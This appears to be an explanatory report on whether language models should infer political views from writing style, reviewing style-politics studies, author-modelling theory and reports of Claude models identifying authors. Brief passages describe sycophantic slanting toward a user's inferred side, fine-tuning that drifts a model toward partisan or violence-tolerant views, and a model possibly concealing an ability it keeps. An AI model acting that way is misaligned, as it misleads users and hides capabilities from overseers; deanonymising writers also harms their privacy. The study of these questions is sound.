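# Whether language models should lose the link between writing style and viewpoint

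## What it would mean to remove the link between style and viewpoint

Large language models learn to predict text from very large collections of human writing. People who disagree about politics or morals tend to write somewhat differently, so a model learns a statistical link between style and viewpoint and can use a person's writing style to estimate their views. Researchers disagree about whether this link is useful or harmful. They also mean different things by removing it, and much of the disagreement depends on which meaning is under discussion.

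Two people might ask the same policy question in different styles. A formal writer asks, "If Congress raised the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, would fewer low-paid workers have jobs?" A casual writer asks, "ok so say congress raises the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, would less low paid workers have jobs or nah". Both want the same fact, and neither says whether the wage should go up. The questions differ in capital letters, punctuation, grammar and slang.

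A model could guess each writer's politics and still give both the same answer, covering what economists have found about employment and where they disagree. Or it could use the guess to answer them differently, for example by leading with job losses for one and higher pay for the other. It could also treat the two versions differently without guessing the writers' politics, perhaps because casual questions in its training text mostly drew short, careless replies.

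Not every difference in treatment is a fault. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) studies models that infer a user's background from indirect cues and tailor their answers to it. Its opening example is the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American, whose football is brown, while "colour" suggests someone British, whose football is black and white. Few people would object to a model that answered accordingly. In another example, the same essay task is written in standard American English, in African-American English and in the English of a second-language learner. A model that wrote worse essays for some of the three would be doing harm. The minimum-wage question is harder to judge. There is one body of evidence on employment, but people with different values care about different parts of it, so an answer fitted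 to the reader might be more relevant or might just be slanted.

### Prediction, fine-tuning and calibration

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. Given the words "The minimum wage should", it assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that might come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers begin with pre-training, in which an automatic procedure runs the model through books, news articles, code and forum threads and adjusts its internal numbers to give a higher probability to whatever the author actually wrote next. This produces a base model, which has been trained only to continue documents.

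Style matters a good deal when a language model predicts the next word. Whether "rise" or "stay" follows "The minimum wage should" depends on who is writing, and everything earlier in the document, including its use of commas, is evidence about who that is. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the next post in a forum thread requires simulating the participants, with their goals, personalities and ways of writing. Estimating from a text who wrote it and what they believe is called author modelling. Models develop this ability without anyone programming it in, because it improves their predictions.

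A base model works poorly as an assistant because it might continue the minimum-wage question with four more questions, as if the text came from an exam paper. Developers therefore fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case dialogues between a user and a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues think of fine-tuning as refining one of the many characters the base model can already write. Whether or not they are right, the model has already learned how style and viewpoint go together before fine-tuning begins.

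A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. For example, if it gives each of a thousand writers a 70 percent chance of favouring a higher minimum wage, about 700 of them should favour it. A model can be calibrated over a whole population and still be wrong about groups within it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all writers are casual and half formal, and that 80 percent of the casual writers and 40 percent of the formal ones favour the increase. A model that ignores style and assigns everyone a 60 percent chance is perfectly calibrated over the whole population, but its estimate is 20 points too low for the casual group and 20 points too high for the formal one. A model that uses style can assign 80 and 40 percent, which is correct for both groups. If it then treats the more likely view as each writer's own, it will still be wrong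 about the one in five casual writers who oppose the increase.

### Style, content and viewpoint

Writing style is how something is said, including the grammar, punctuation, dialect, register (level of formality) and function words (small words such as "the", "of" and "but"). Content is what is said, meaning the claims a text makes and the questions it asks. Viewpoint is a person's political, moral or social opinions, which may not appear in the text at all. Someone who writes "I'm a committed Democrat" has disclosed a viewpoint through content. The two minimum-wage writers have not stated a viewpoint, so any guess about theirs has to come from style.

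Few cases are that clean, and even the football example is less clean than it looks. Spelling is clearly a matter of style, but here it helps settle which ball the question is about, and so what the question means.

Word choice is more troublesome. "Undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" can refer to the same people, but the second phrase emphasizes the breach of law, while the first reduces it to missing papers. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, built matched questions around such terms. One pair asks whether Britain should send military assistance to "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion" or to "the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation". Both versions describe the same policy, but "unprovoked" is a claim that a reader could dispute. Before collecting any data, the researchers registered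 a hypothesis that assumed the meaning would stay constant across each pair. They later narrowed it to a test of politically loaded wording because the terms carry their own presuppositions. When a model's answer shifts between two such versions, it may be responding to what the question implies as well as to who seems to be asking.

Philosophers have worked on this problem since 1892, when Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from how it presents that thing. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, use the terms denotation and connotation: "estate tax" and "death tax" denote the same tax but connote different attitudes to it. They found that the lists of numbers language programs use to represent words mix the two, with words clustering by party about as strongly as by policy. As a result, a search for "taxpayer-funded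 healthcare" could return "horror stories" as readily as "affordable healthcare".

To separate connotation from denotation, they used the speaker's party or the publisher's political leaning as a label for connotation. They had no denotation label for their news articles, so they treated whatever the partisan label didn't explain as denotation, a procedure they concede "feels a bit backward". In practice, the available labels determined where they drew the line between wording and meaning.

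Rewriting a text in another dialect can also change its content. In Jin and colleagues' essay task, the standard version of the prompt ends by telling the writer to give specific reasons, while the African-American English version, which GPT-4 produced, ends with "Why you say that?" An essay with fewer specific reasons would be a fair response to the second version and wouldn't indicate prejudice in the model.

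It seems best to treat the boundary between style and content as a gradient. Punctuation and function words are near the style end, and loaded terms are somewhere in the middle. Premises are content, however heated their tone. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that asks about each of 100 topics in five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, one question contains the phrase "racist border militarization" and another begins "Our country is being invaded". These questions differ in tone but mostly in what they assert, so a model that answered them differently might only be correcting different assertions.

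### Three meanings of "removal"

Removing the link can mean making the model unable to infer viewpoint from style. Nothing in its internal workings would then allow a better-than-average guess about the casual writer's politics, even if someone asked for one. Concept erasure aims at this by changing a model's internal representations so that a given attribute can no longer be read from them. Jin and colleagues mention this possibility when they suggest making a model "blind" to a background that the user reveals only implicitly. They also distinguish whether a model does personalise from whether it can. A model may identify a user's background without using it, but a different prompt might still cause it to do so. Removing the inference would prevent this.

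Removal can also mean that the model still infers viewpoint from style, but its answer does not depend on that inference. Both writers asking about the minimum wage would get the same findings and caveats. This is called counterfactual invariance, which means that the output stays the same when only one feature of the input, here style, changes. OpenAI states a similar standard, that a model's objectivity "should be invariant to prompt slant", but it allows the model to mirror the user's tone. The casual writer could therefore get a casual reply, as long as the substance stayed the same.

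OpenAI has since applied the same idea to what a model remembers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example from the October 2026 revision of the company's public document on how its models should behave. A user who said in an earlier conversation that they were a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on federal agencies. The good answer presents the arguments of both the decision's supporters and its critics, while the bad one takes the Democratic side without saying so. The example doesn't require the model to forget the user's party. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the document lets users ask openly for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they want to hear, which would be a form of sycophancy. The example involves a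 stated allegiance, and a guess from someone's punctuation is a much weaker reason to slant an answer, so the rule should cover such guesses too.

In the remaining sense, removing the link means that the opinions the model itself expresses would no longer depend on the style of its training text or of the prompt, whoever is asking. If a user asked for a briefing on the minimum wage in the voice of a small-town newspaper and again in the voice of a graduate seminar, both versions would reach the same conclusion in different vocabulary. As an example of the effect of training text, Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. Learning the old names had led the model to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, and a model could plausibly pick up nineteenth-century opinions the same way.

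Related political drift does occur during fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares how a model continues the words "The proper role of government in people's lives is" before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Before, the model wrote about protecting rights and providing education and disaster relief. Afterwards, it criticized legislators for forcing Americans into socialism, though the prompt gave no reason to. For *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained a "coastal" and a "southern" model only on preferences about sports teams, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. The models' political answers did change, but the researchers could find no clear reason for the particular changes. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent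 Ideology* (2026), fine-tuning on right-coded economics alone produced a model that attributed racial disparities mainly to skills and preferences, and fine-tuning on left-coded economics produced one that was open to political violence.

In all of these experiments, though, the training text differed in subject matter or in the positions it took. The same is true of the broader finding in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) that models' political stances correlate with those in their training documents (0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect match). These results make it plausible that style alone could shift a model's opinions, but they don't isolate the effect of style.

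An argument for one of these removals need not support the others. Someone who objects to political profiling on privacy grounds wants the model to stop inferring users' politics, even if the inference never affects its answers. For someone who mainly wants equal answers, the inference can stay. Erasing it would help less than expected, because a model that doesn't know a casual writer's politics might still give casual writers thinner answers. A model could also treat every user identically while giving them all the same partisan answer, because its opinions came from its training text. OpenAI's test accordingly scores a model's own political opinions separately from its tendency to amplify the user's. Likewise, an objection to one removal may not apply equally to another. The objection that a model needs style to predict well is a reason not to erase the inference, but it has little force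 against a rule about what goes into an answer.

### The two positions

Those who would keep the link argue that style is evidence about the writer. A language model works by predicting text from earlier text, so barring it from some of the evidence in that text would make its estimates about the people it deals with worse, without making it more honest with them. Attentive human readers routinely make the same kind of inference. A teacher or a doctor hears how someone talks and adjusts the explanation, and most people take that as a courtesy. On this view, the inference is an ordinary part of understanding language, and abuses of it call for rules about particular uses.

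People who want to remove the link argue that the two people who asked about the minimum wage should get the same answer because they asked the same question, and that neither agreed to have their politics inferred from their grammar. Dialect and register come largely from where a person grew up and went to school, so guessing someone's views from them means applying a judgement about a group to a person who may not fit it. They also argue that a source of information used by millions of people should not tell each group what it supposedly wants to hear. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) similarly says a model should treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis and should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, though it concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Most people who hold this position want equal answers.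 Some also want the model to stop guessing users' views at all, because they doubt that a model able to guess them will reliably ignore the guess.

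## How much writing style reveals about an author's views

Both positions assume that writing style carries information about a person's views. If it carried none, a model would lose nothing by ignoring it, and a model that acted on it would just be making mistakes. The strength of the link that researchers find depends mostly on what they count as style. Vocabulary and choice of subject reveal more about views than grammar and function words, which give only a faint signal. Many published accuracy figures combine all of these.

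### Nouns and conservatives

The best-known claim about grammar and politics is that conservatives prefer nouns to adjectives when describing people. In *On the Grammar of Politics*, Cichocka, Bilewicz and colleagues (2016) reasoned that conservatives have a greater need for order and certainty, and that a noun makes a trait sound more permanent than an adjective does. They asked 189 Polish students to choose endings for ten sentences about people. For example, students chose whether Magda, who has no doubts about her business, "is an optimist" or "is optimistic".

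Socially conservative students picked nouns slightly more often, with a correlation (r) of 0.16. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 3 percent. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, someone who used noun choice to guess whether a student was in the more conservative half of the group would be right about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

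The Polish study is useful because every student completed the same sentences, so their choice of topic couldn't reveal their politics. Political views correlated with a preference for nouns over adjectives (0.21) but showed almost no correlation with a preference for nouns over verbs (0.02), although the theory predicted both. A similar test in Lebanon found a higher correlation, 0.29, but used only three sentences and fewer than 70 people.

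In their third study, Cichocka and colleagues counted parts of speech in 101 major speeches by American presidents from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama. Nouns made up 26 percent of the words in Republican speeches and 25 percent in Democratic ones. Because noun use varies little between speeches, this one-point gap amounts to half a standard deviation. In a random pair of speeches, one from each party, the Republican one would have the higher share of nouns about 64 percent of the time. The speeches came from only 13 presidents, though, each with his own habits and speechwriters, so the evidence is weaker than if 101 different people had given them.

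In the Language Log blog post *Political nouniness*, the linguist Mark Liberman checked the result with different speeches and software. He compared 52 of George W. Bush's radio addresses from 2008 with 50 of Obama's from 2010 and, somewhat to his surprise, found a bigger gap, with 26.6 percent nouns for Bush and 22.8 percent for Obama. He criticized newspapers for presenting the weak sentence-completion results as a simple way to spot conservatives.

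His figures also show that it is hard to measure grammar separately from topic. More than half of the gap between Bush and Obama comes from proper nouns, which made up 5.4 percent of Bush's words and 3.2 percent of Obama's. How often a speech names people, places and institutions depends a good deal on its topic.

### Counting words on Twitter

Social media studies have much larger samples. *Ideological Differences in Language Use* (Sterling, 2016) examined the language of 24,988 Twitter users with dictionary software, which counts how many of a person's words appear on prepared lists for categories such as certainty, religion or anxiety. Of 28 predicted differences between liberals and conservatives, 14 were statistically significant, 13 of them in the predicted direction. The later journal article, *Political Psycholinguistics* (Sterling, Jost and Bonneau, 2020), tested 27 hypotheses with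 32 dictionaries and reported significant differences in 23 cases.

In a sample of 25,000 people, a correlation of about 0.012 is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level but useless for guessing anyone's politics. Many of the dictionaries also measure content, so people who use more words about threat, tradition or death may simply be writing about crime, church or war.

Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) measured the size of these differences in *Beyond Binary Labels*. They surveyed 3,938 American Twitter users, who placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal, and compared their tweets with age and gender held constant. Very liberal users used more adverbs and conjunctions than very conservative users (correlations of about 0.16 for each), while very conservative users wrote "you" more often (0.10). Religious words separated the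 two groups somewhat better (0.20), and a cluster of words around "god" and "pray" separated them best (0.25). Between moderate conservatives and moderate liberals, the differences in adverbs and conjunctions disappeared, and the clearest remaining difference in function words was that the conservatives used "we" a little more (0.09).

These style correlations are about as large as the Polish one, and they come from people at opposite ends of the scale, where differences should be easiest to find.

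Some differences even change direction from one study to another. Sterling and colleagues found more anxious language among conservatives, while Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues found more of it among the very liberal. *Twitter Language Use Reflects Psychological Differences between Democrats and Republicans* (Sylwester and Purver, 2015) compared about 10,700 followers of the two parties' congressional accounts and found more anxious language among Democrats. A model or person that learned the pattern from one of these samples could get it backwards in another.

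Sylwester and Purver also found that each extra percentage point of "I", "me" and "mine" in a person's tweets raised the odds that they followed the Democrats by 11 percent, and each extra point of "we", "us" and "our" raised the odds that they followed the Republicans by 14 percent. The statistical model behind these figures fitted the data poorly until the researchers removed outliers, which cut the sample from 10,758 to 4,040. Topic words differed between the two groups even without removing outliers. Republican followers used "Benghazi", the site of a 2012 attack on American diplomats, about four times as often as Democratic followers did.

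The word that most distinguished the two groups was "the", which Republican followers used more. When the researchers looked at the tweets, the reason seemed to be phrases such as "the lord", "the government" and "the senate". The count of "the" therefore partly reflected religion and politics, not just style.

### Synonyms

Synonyms offer another way to hold meaning roughly constant. Sloman, Oppenheimer and DeDeo (2021), in *Can we detect conditioned variation in political speech?*, took 13.5 million words spoken in the US House of Representatives between 2012 and 2017 and gave each word *w* a score:

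log₂ [ P(*w* | Republican) / P(*w* | Democrat) ]

The top of the fraction is the share of all Republican words that are *w*, and the bottom is the same share for Democrats. A word that Republicans use twice as often scores 1, a word that Democrats use twice as often scores −1, and a word both use equally often scores 0. "Monetary" scored as Republican and "financial" as Democratic, though the two mean nearly the same thing. *The Politics of Synonyms* (Kish, 2021), a university news release about the research, gives "folks" and "people" as another such pair.

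8,345 words leaned Republican and 7,873 leaned Democratic, but almost any word will lean one way or the other by chance. Sloman and colleagues therefore checked the scores against transcripts of presidential debates. Of the 2,408 words that appeared in both sources, 59 percent leaned the same way in both, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.33. Words with a strong lean were more consistent across the two. Word choice does have a partisan pattern, but a good part of what looks partisan in one setting doesn't carry over to another.

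Ordinary readers can detect some of this pattern. In four experiments, participants matched words to parties more often than chance, even when the experiments controlled for the words' meanings. They did much worse than people in earlier studies who judged traits such as age and gender and were right about 70 percent of the time.

Politicians' language is a questionable guide to how individuals write, because communications teams write some of it. Sterling repeated the dictionary tests on 529 members of Congress and found weaker links between ideology and language in their floor speeches than in their social media posts. When Sterling asked 37 congressional offices who wrote the posts, 23 replied that the member had very little direct influence on them.

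### Two studies of Reddit users

An average difference between groups doesn't show how well anyone can guess an individual's politics. Two studies of Reddit, a site divided into thousands of topic forums called subreddits, tested this directly and got very different results.

For *Style over substance*, Holmes, Cribbin and Ferenczi (2023) collected posts by 8,608 people in the forums r/democrats and r/republican and trained three classifiers to tell the two groups apart. One used only the words of the posts. The other two also used counts of stylistic features such as pronouns, punctuation and sentence length, chosen in one case for their supposed links to political psychology. All three were right about 81 percent of the time on political posts. On posts by 830 of the same people in two other forums, one for judging moral dilemmas and one for sharing interesting facts, accuracy fell to between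 51 and 54 percent. Guessing for 830 people would usually be right between 46.6 and 53.4 percent of the time, so two of the classifiers did no better than chance and the third did only slightly better.

There was also little support here for the noun theory. Holmes and colleagues combined nouns and other supposed signs of a need for certainty into one score, which did not differ significantly between Republican and Democratic authors. A score for signs of a preference for hierarchy did differ, but Democrats scored higher, the opposite of what the psychological literature predicted.

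Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had much more success with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it writing by 1,992 Reddit users who were popular commenters in either r/Conservative or r/democrats, excluding anything they had written in those two forums, and asked which party each writer's views were closer to. They also tested it on 3,511 members of Debate.org who had stated their party.

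They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of people labelled Republican who are Republican, and recall is the share of Republicans that the model correctly labels. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Suppose a model sorts 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, labels 90 people Republican and is right about 70 of them. Its precision is 70/90, or 0.78, its recall is 0.70, and its F1 for Republicans is 0.74. The same calculation for Democrats gives 0.76, so the average is 0.75. The model labelled 150 of the 200 people correctly, so its accuracy is also 75 percent. When the groups are the same size, the averaged F1 score is usually close to accuracy, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

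| Study and text | Score |
|---|---|
| Holmes and colleagues: political posts | 81–82% accuracy |
| Holmes and colleagues: same authors, two non-political forums | 51–54% accuracy |
| Lee and colleagues: GPT-4o, one general Reddit text | F1 0.61 |
| Lee and colleagues: GPT-4o, all of a person's general Reddit texts | F1 0.80 |
| Lee and colleagues: the same, with political-looking texts filtered out | F1 0.72 |
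| Lee and colleagues: GPT-4o, all of a person's general Debate.org texts | F1 0.69 |

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Much of the rise from 0.61 to 0.80 comes from having more text per person. A guesser who is right 60 percent of the time on single texts will be right about 79 percent of the time by taking the majority of guesses across 15 unrelated texts. In practice a simple vote gains less, because one person's texts are related, and someone whose style misleads the guesser in one forum may do so in others.

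Lee and colleagues improved on the simple vote by having GPT-4o rate its confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. The model did no better than chance at the lowest confidence, but its F1 was above 0.8 at the highest. They got the score of 0.80 per person by discarding most of each person's texts and taking a majority vote among only those with the highest confidence.

The lower figure is more relevant to someone typing a single question to a chatbot, but even it overstates how much one question reveals, because each "text" in the Reddit data was everything a person had recently written in one forum. The higher figure better fits a system that remembers months of conversation.

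A better model explains less of the gap than one might expect. Lee and colleagues also trained conventional classifiers on part of their data and compared them with GPT-4o on the rest. On single general texts from Reddit, the best classifier scored 0.58 and GPT-4o scored 0.61. With a simple majority vote across each person's texts, they scored 0.62 and 0.64. Confidence ratings raised GPT-4o's score to 0.69 in this comparison. That was still well below 0.80, probably because each test used only a fifth of the data and so only some of each person's writing. GPT-4o did have a large practical advantage, because it needed no labelled examples. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these scores may understate what they can do.

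The comparison also suggests caution in interpreting the near-chance scores that Holmes and colleagues reported. Their classifiers had learned from political posts, where the vocabulary of party politics is an easy guide to the writer's views, and that vocabulary is mostly missing from a forum about interesting facts. The scores show that what the classifiers had learned did not transfer, but the non-political posts may still have contained information about their writers' politics.

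The remaining explanation is subject matter, which seems to account for a lot. Lee and colleagues counted a forum as general if GPT-4o put it in any category other than politics based on its description. The most frequently used "general" forums included FOXNEWS, climateskeptics, MarchAgainstNazis and Anarcho_Capitalism. What people post in those forums is enough to guess their politics, without analyzing their writing style. When the researchers used a trained filter to remove texts that looked political, GPT-4o's score per person fell from 0.80 to 0.72. The filter was unreliable on Reddit, so some political text probably remained.

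Accuracy also varied by subject. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.74 on debates about religion and about 0.70 on science, but it did worse on sports, music, fashion and films. If it had inferred people's views mainly from their writing style, it should have done about as well on subjects like sports.

The words associated with confident guesses also suggest that the model relied on content rather than style. They included "Tesla" in discussions of cars, "Taylor Swift" in music and "boomer" in entertainment. These words reflect topic and vocabulary, and a person could use them in any style. Other high-confidence words, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", were about equally common in both parties, so their presence alone could not have indicated which party a writer favoured. The model most likely used what people said about those issues.

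However, Lee and colleagues removed common function words before running this word analysis, so it could not have detected any contribution from those words. They also found that GPT-4o did better on subjects whose participants often also joined political debates, and they suggest that such people carry their habits of speech from one subject to another. That may be so, but those subjects also tended to be closer to politics in content, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Even a consistent personal style may let a model recognise a particular author, as some recent models can, without revealing how that author votes.

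A cleaner test would give people with known views the same non-political writing task and give a model only the function words, punctuation and sentence structure from their texts. Another would rewrite all the texts in one uniform style and measure how much accuracy was left. Lee and colleagues filtered topics but did not hold them fixed. The Polish sentence task comes closer to a clean test, and it found a very small effect. In political debates, both sides answer the same questions, but there are usually too few speakers. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an analysis of Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 debate answers in which the two were about equally specific, but Harris used nearly twice as many figurative framings. With only two speakers, the analysis cannot show whether that difference is between parties or between people.

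On this evidence, style alone probably makes a guess about a stranger's politics a few percentage points more accurate when the writing sample is short. It may add more over a long record, but the figure of 0.80 doesn't show how much.

### Age, place and time

Some of the stylistic cues that predict an author's politics reflect age or gender. In the survey by Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, very conservative users were older than average (35 against 31) and more likely to be men (44 percent against 35). A model that detected an older person's way of writing could therefore guess "conservative" and be right more often than chance, without detecting anything conservative in the writing. The researchers controlled for age and gender in their correlations but not in their prediction tests, because the two traits help prediction.

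Location can have the same effect. In Sylwester and Purver's data, the words that best distinguished the Democrats' followers included British-spelled forms of "favourite" and "realise", along with "Arsenal", "Delhi" and "Kenya". This is probably because the Democratic accounts had more followers outside the United States. British spelling is a style cue, and it did predict which party people followed, but it would not help tell an American liberal from an American conservative.

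Education and social class are harder to deal with. They affect grammar, spelling and formality, they are related to voting, and none of these studies of social media users controlled for them. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues held age and gender constant and found that internet slang such as "u", "lol" and "gonna" was slightly more common among very conservative users than among very liberal ones (0.12). This is a reason not to assume that the casual writer who asked about the minimum wage is young and therefore leans left.

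A classifier can also learn differences that are only temporary. Holmes and colleagues describe an earlier program that seemed to sort members of the Canadian parliament by party but had apparently learned to tell government from opposition. It failed when tested on speeches from a period when power had changed hands.

Partisan language also changes over time. Chicago Booth's *How to Talk Like a Democrat (or a Republican)* describes an analysis of more than 700,000 two-word phrases from congressional speeches. It found that "tax break" became partisan only in the late twentieth century and that the parties' language moved further apart from the 1980s onwards. Language can also change within a few years. PsyPost (2026) reports on research into "distorted" language, which is associated with exaggerated or all-or-nothing thinking. Between 2016 and 2020, left-leaning users wrote more of it as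 their views became more extreme, while right-leaning users started from a higher level and showed a weaker link. A model may therefore apply associations from the year its training text ends to people writing in a different year.

Finally, most of these studies sort Americans into two parties, and often into the most committed members of each. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy. Their score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen liberal as more liberal than a randomly chosen conservative, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.89 for people who followed several politicians from one side and none from the other, 0.79 for people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative, and 0.58 for moderates on either side. When predicting a person's exact position on the seven-point scale, their best model was right 28 percent of the time, compared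 with 20 percent for always naming the most common answer. The researchers had already left out 399 people who described themselves as apathetic or as something other than liberal or conservative.

A party label also groups opinions that need not go together. Cichocka and colleagues found that in both Poland and Lebanon, a preference for nouns was associated with social conservatism but not with economic conservatism. Even if that finding is right, noun use would not show whether either of the people asking about the minimum wage wanted it raised.

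## How language models infer an author and continue in that author's voice

A cue that barely helps anyone guess a stranger's politics can still help a language model predict text, because the model makes a new prediction at every word and can combine many weak cues. Even a slightly better guess about the writer improves its predictions by an amount that can be calculated.

### From the writer to the next word

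An ideal predictor would combine its guesses about the writer like this:

P(word | text so far) = Σₐ P(*a* | text so far) × P(word | *a*, text so far)

The letter *a* stands for a possible author or type of author, and Σ means summing over all of them. The first factor is the probability that *a* wrote the text so far. The second is the probability that *a* would write this word next.

Suppose half of the people who write about the minimum wage support an increase and half oppose it. Suppose also that after the words "The minimum wage should", supporters write "rise" 60 percent of the time and opponents 10 percent. If a language model has no other information about the writer, it should give "rise" a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

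Now suppose the document began without capital letters, as 30 percent of supporters' texts do and 20 percent of opponents' texts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer is a supporter rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6

and the probability of "rise" goes up to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. For a text that does use capitals, the same calculation gives 0.33. Over many documents, a model that reacts to the capitals will predict slightly better than one that always gives 0.35, so training favours it. Ten independent cues of the same strength, all pointing the same way, would make the model 98 percent sure that it was reading a supporter. Real cues overlap, though, since someone who skips capitals probably skips apostrophes too.

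When the model writes, its own words also become evidence about the author. It selects the next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If it selects "rise" after the casual opening, the probability that the author is a supporter increases from 0.6 to (0.6 × 0.6) / 0.40 = 0.9, and the model will mostly go on as a supporter would. If it selects any other word, the probability falls to 0.4. A base model therefore drifts towards one possible writer and continues as that person, rather than averaging the opinions of casual writers. Over many attempts, about 60 percent of its casual texts would come from imagined supporters.

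The formula describes what a perfect predictor would do, and it takes experiments to find out whether a neural network does anything similar.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

The theory in its current form goes back to *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). Andreas argues that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. These representations, he argues, then shape what the model writes, much as a person's beliefs and intentions shape their writing.

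Andreas demonstrated both with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including any contradictions. Each article has a single author and consists of ten statements that the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles this way and trained a small neural network to predict them, without any information about who wrote each one.

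The network then generated its own articles. Of these, 31 percent fitted an A author, 33 percent fitted a B author, and 36 percent fitted only an author who believed both sets. The network had learned that a single article usually doesn't contradict itself, even though the encyclopedia as a whole does, and it reproduced the three kinds of author in nearly the right proportions.

To test the first claim more directly, Andreas trained a simple classifier to predict the type of author from the network's internal numbers halfway through an article. It was right 98 percent of the time on new articles, which is probably about as good as possible. If the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, an author who believes both will draw the first five statements from the same set one time in 16. Since a third of the authors are of this kind, even a perfect classifier would misclassify about 2 percent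 of articles at that point.

To test the second claim, Andreas set the network's starting state to the average of its states on A articles. The network then produced A-type text 89 percent of the time, and the remaining samples were consistent with an author who believed both sets. The network's information about the author therefore affected the content of its text.

The experiment doesn't vary writing style, however. Its imaginary authors differ only in what they assert, so it shows that a network can infer further beliefs from stated ones. In the formula, a missing capital letter and a stated belief both count as evidence about the author, but that doesn't prove that real models learn much about opinions from capitalization. Andreas's clearest example from real language has the same limit, because it involves product reviews, and reviewers normally reveal their verdict through what they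 say. Researchers had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one internal unit that tracked whether a reviewer liked the product. In a separate set of film reviews, the unit matched the reviewers' overall verdicts 92 percent of the time, and forcing its value up or down made the network write praise or complaints.

Andreas also argues that there is no reason to expect a model trained on text by people who disagree to have one set of beliefs of its own. The beliefs it expresses are those of whichever author it is modelling at the time. If that is right, the opinion a base model gives on the minimum wage depends on the author it infers from the text it is continuing.

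A chat with an assistant is more complicated because it has two authors. When the casual writer asks about the minimum wage, the model can infer that person's likely views, but it must continue as the assistant. The user's style affects the reply only if training has linked certain kinds of questioner with certain kinds of answer.

### Claude and the unpublished drafts

Since 2022, there have been reports of language models identifying who wrote a text, an ability some users call "truesight". In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series. The model named her as the most likely author. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel (which took about 500 words) and a college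 application essay from 15 years earlier. She had turned off the features that could reveal her account details, and a friend got the same result with the column on his own computer.

A model that recognises a columnist from her prose could infer her viewpoint much more accurately, because it can draw on what it has learned about her published opinions. Grammar alone is weak evidence of a writer's politics. None of these reports tested whether the model used what it had learned about an author in this way.

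These reports are also anecdotes, mostly from people who tested their own writing a few times. In *Claude knows who you are*, a little-known blogger reports that Opus 4.7 named him from two new paragraphs at least 90 percent of the time one day and about 15 percent of the time the next. Readers who tried it had mixed results. A few found that the model could still receive saved instructions or an approximate location in private mode. One reader pointed out that if a thousand people try this and it works for ten, those ten will post that anonymity is over and the rest won't post at all.

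Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers replicated Piper's finding, but with a passage from a book published in 2019, which the model may have seen in training. Werdmüller's two tests in *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing* are more informative. Opus recognised him from an essay on social networks and journalism, his usual topics, but not from a piece of his fiction. The reasons it gave for the correct answer were mostly about subject matter.

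The model's stated reasons are poor evidence. Piper found some of them to be nonsense, such as ChatGPT's claim that her teenage essay was clearly the work of someone who would grow up to explain complex policy.

In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi ran the same short prompt 30 times, and the model gave his exact name 12 times. In 17 of the other 18 runs, it named another Finnish writer from the same online community. The prompt made his nationality fairly plain, so the result is less impressive than it seems. With a longer English text, he cut sentences from the end until the model stopped recognising him. Removing one awkwardly built sentence about his fear of seeming unscientific lowered the score from 6 out of 12 to 0 out of 12, which he reads as a sign that the model was using style. That may be right, but removing the sentence also removed its content,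 which the model may have been using instead.

According to *Claude doesn't know who you are*, Anthropic's next version, Opus 4.8, refused to identify authors much more often than Opus 4.7 and never named the blogger whom Opus 4.7 had recognised. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had lost the ability or had learned not to show it. *Truesight*, a proposal for testing what models can tell about authors, warns about this gap between what a model can infer and what it tells the user.

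### Recognition at scale

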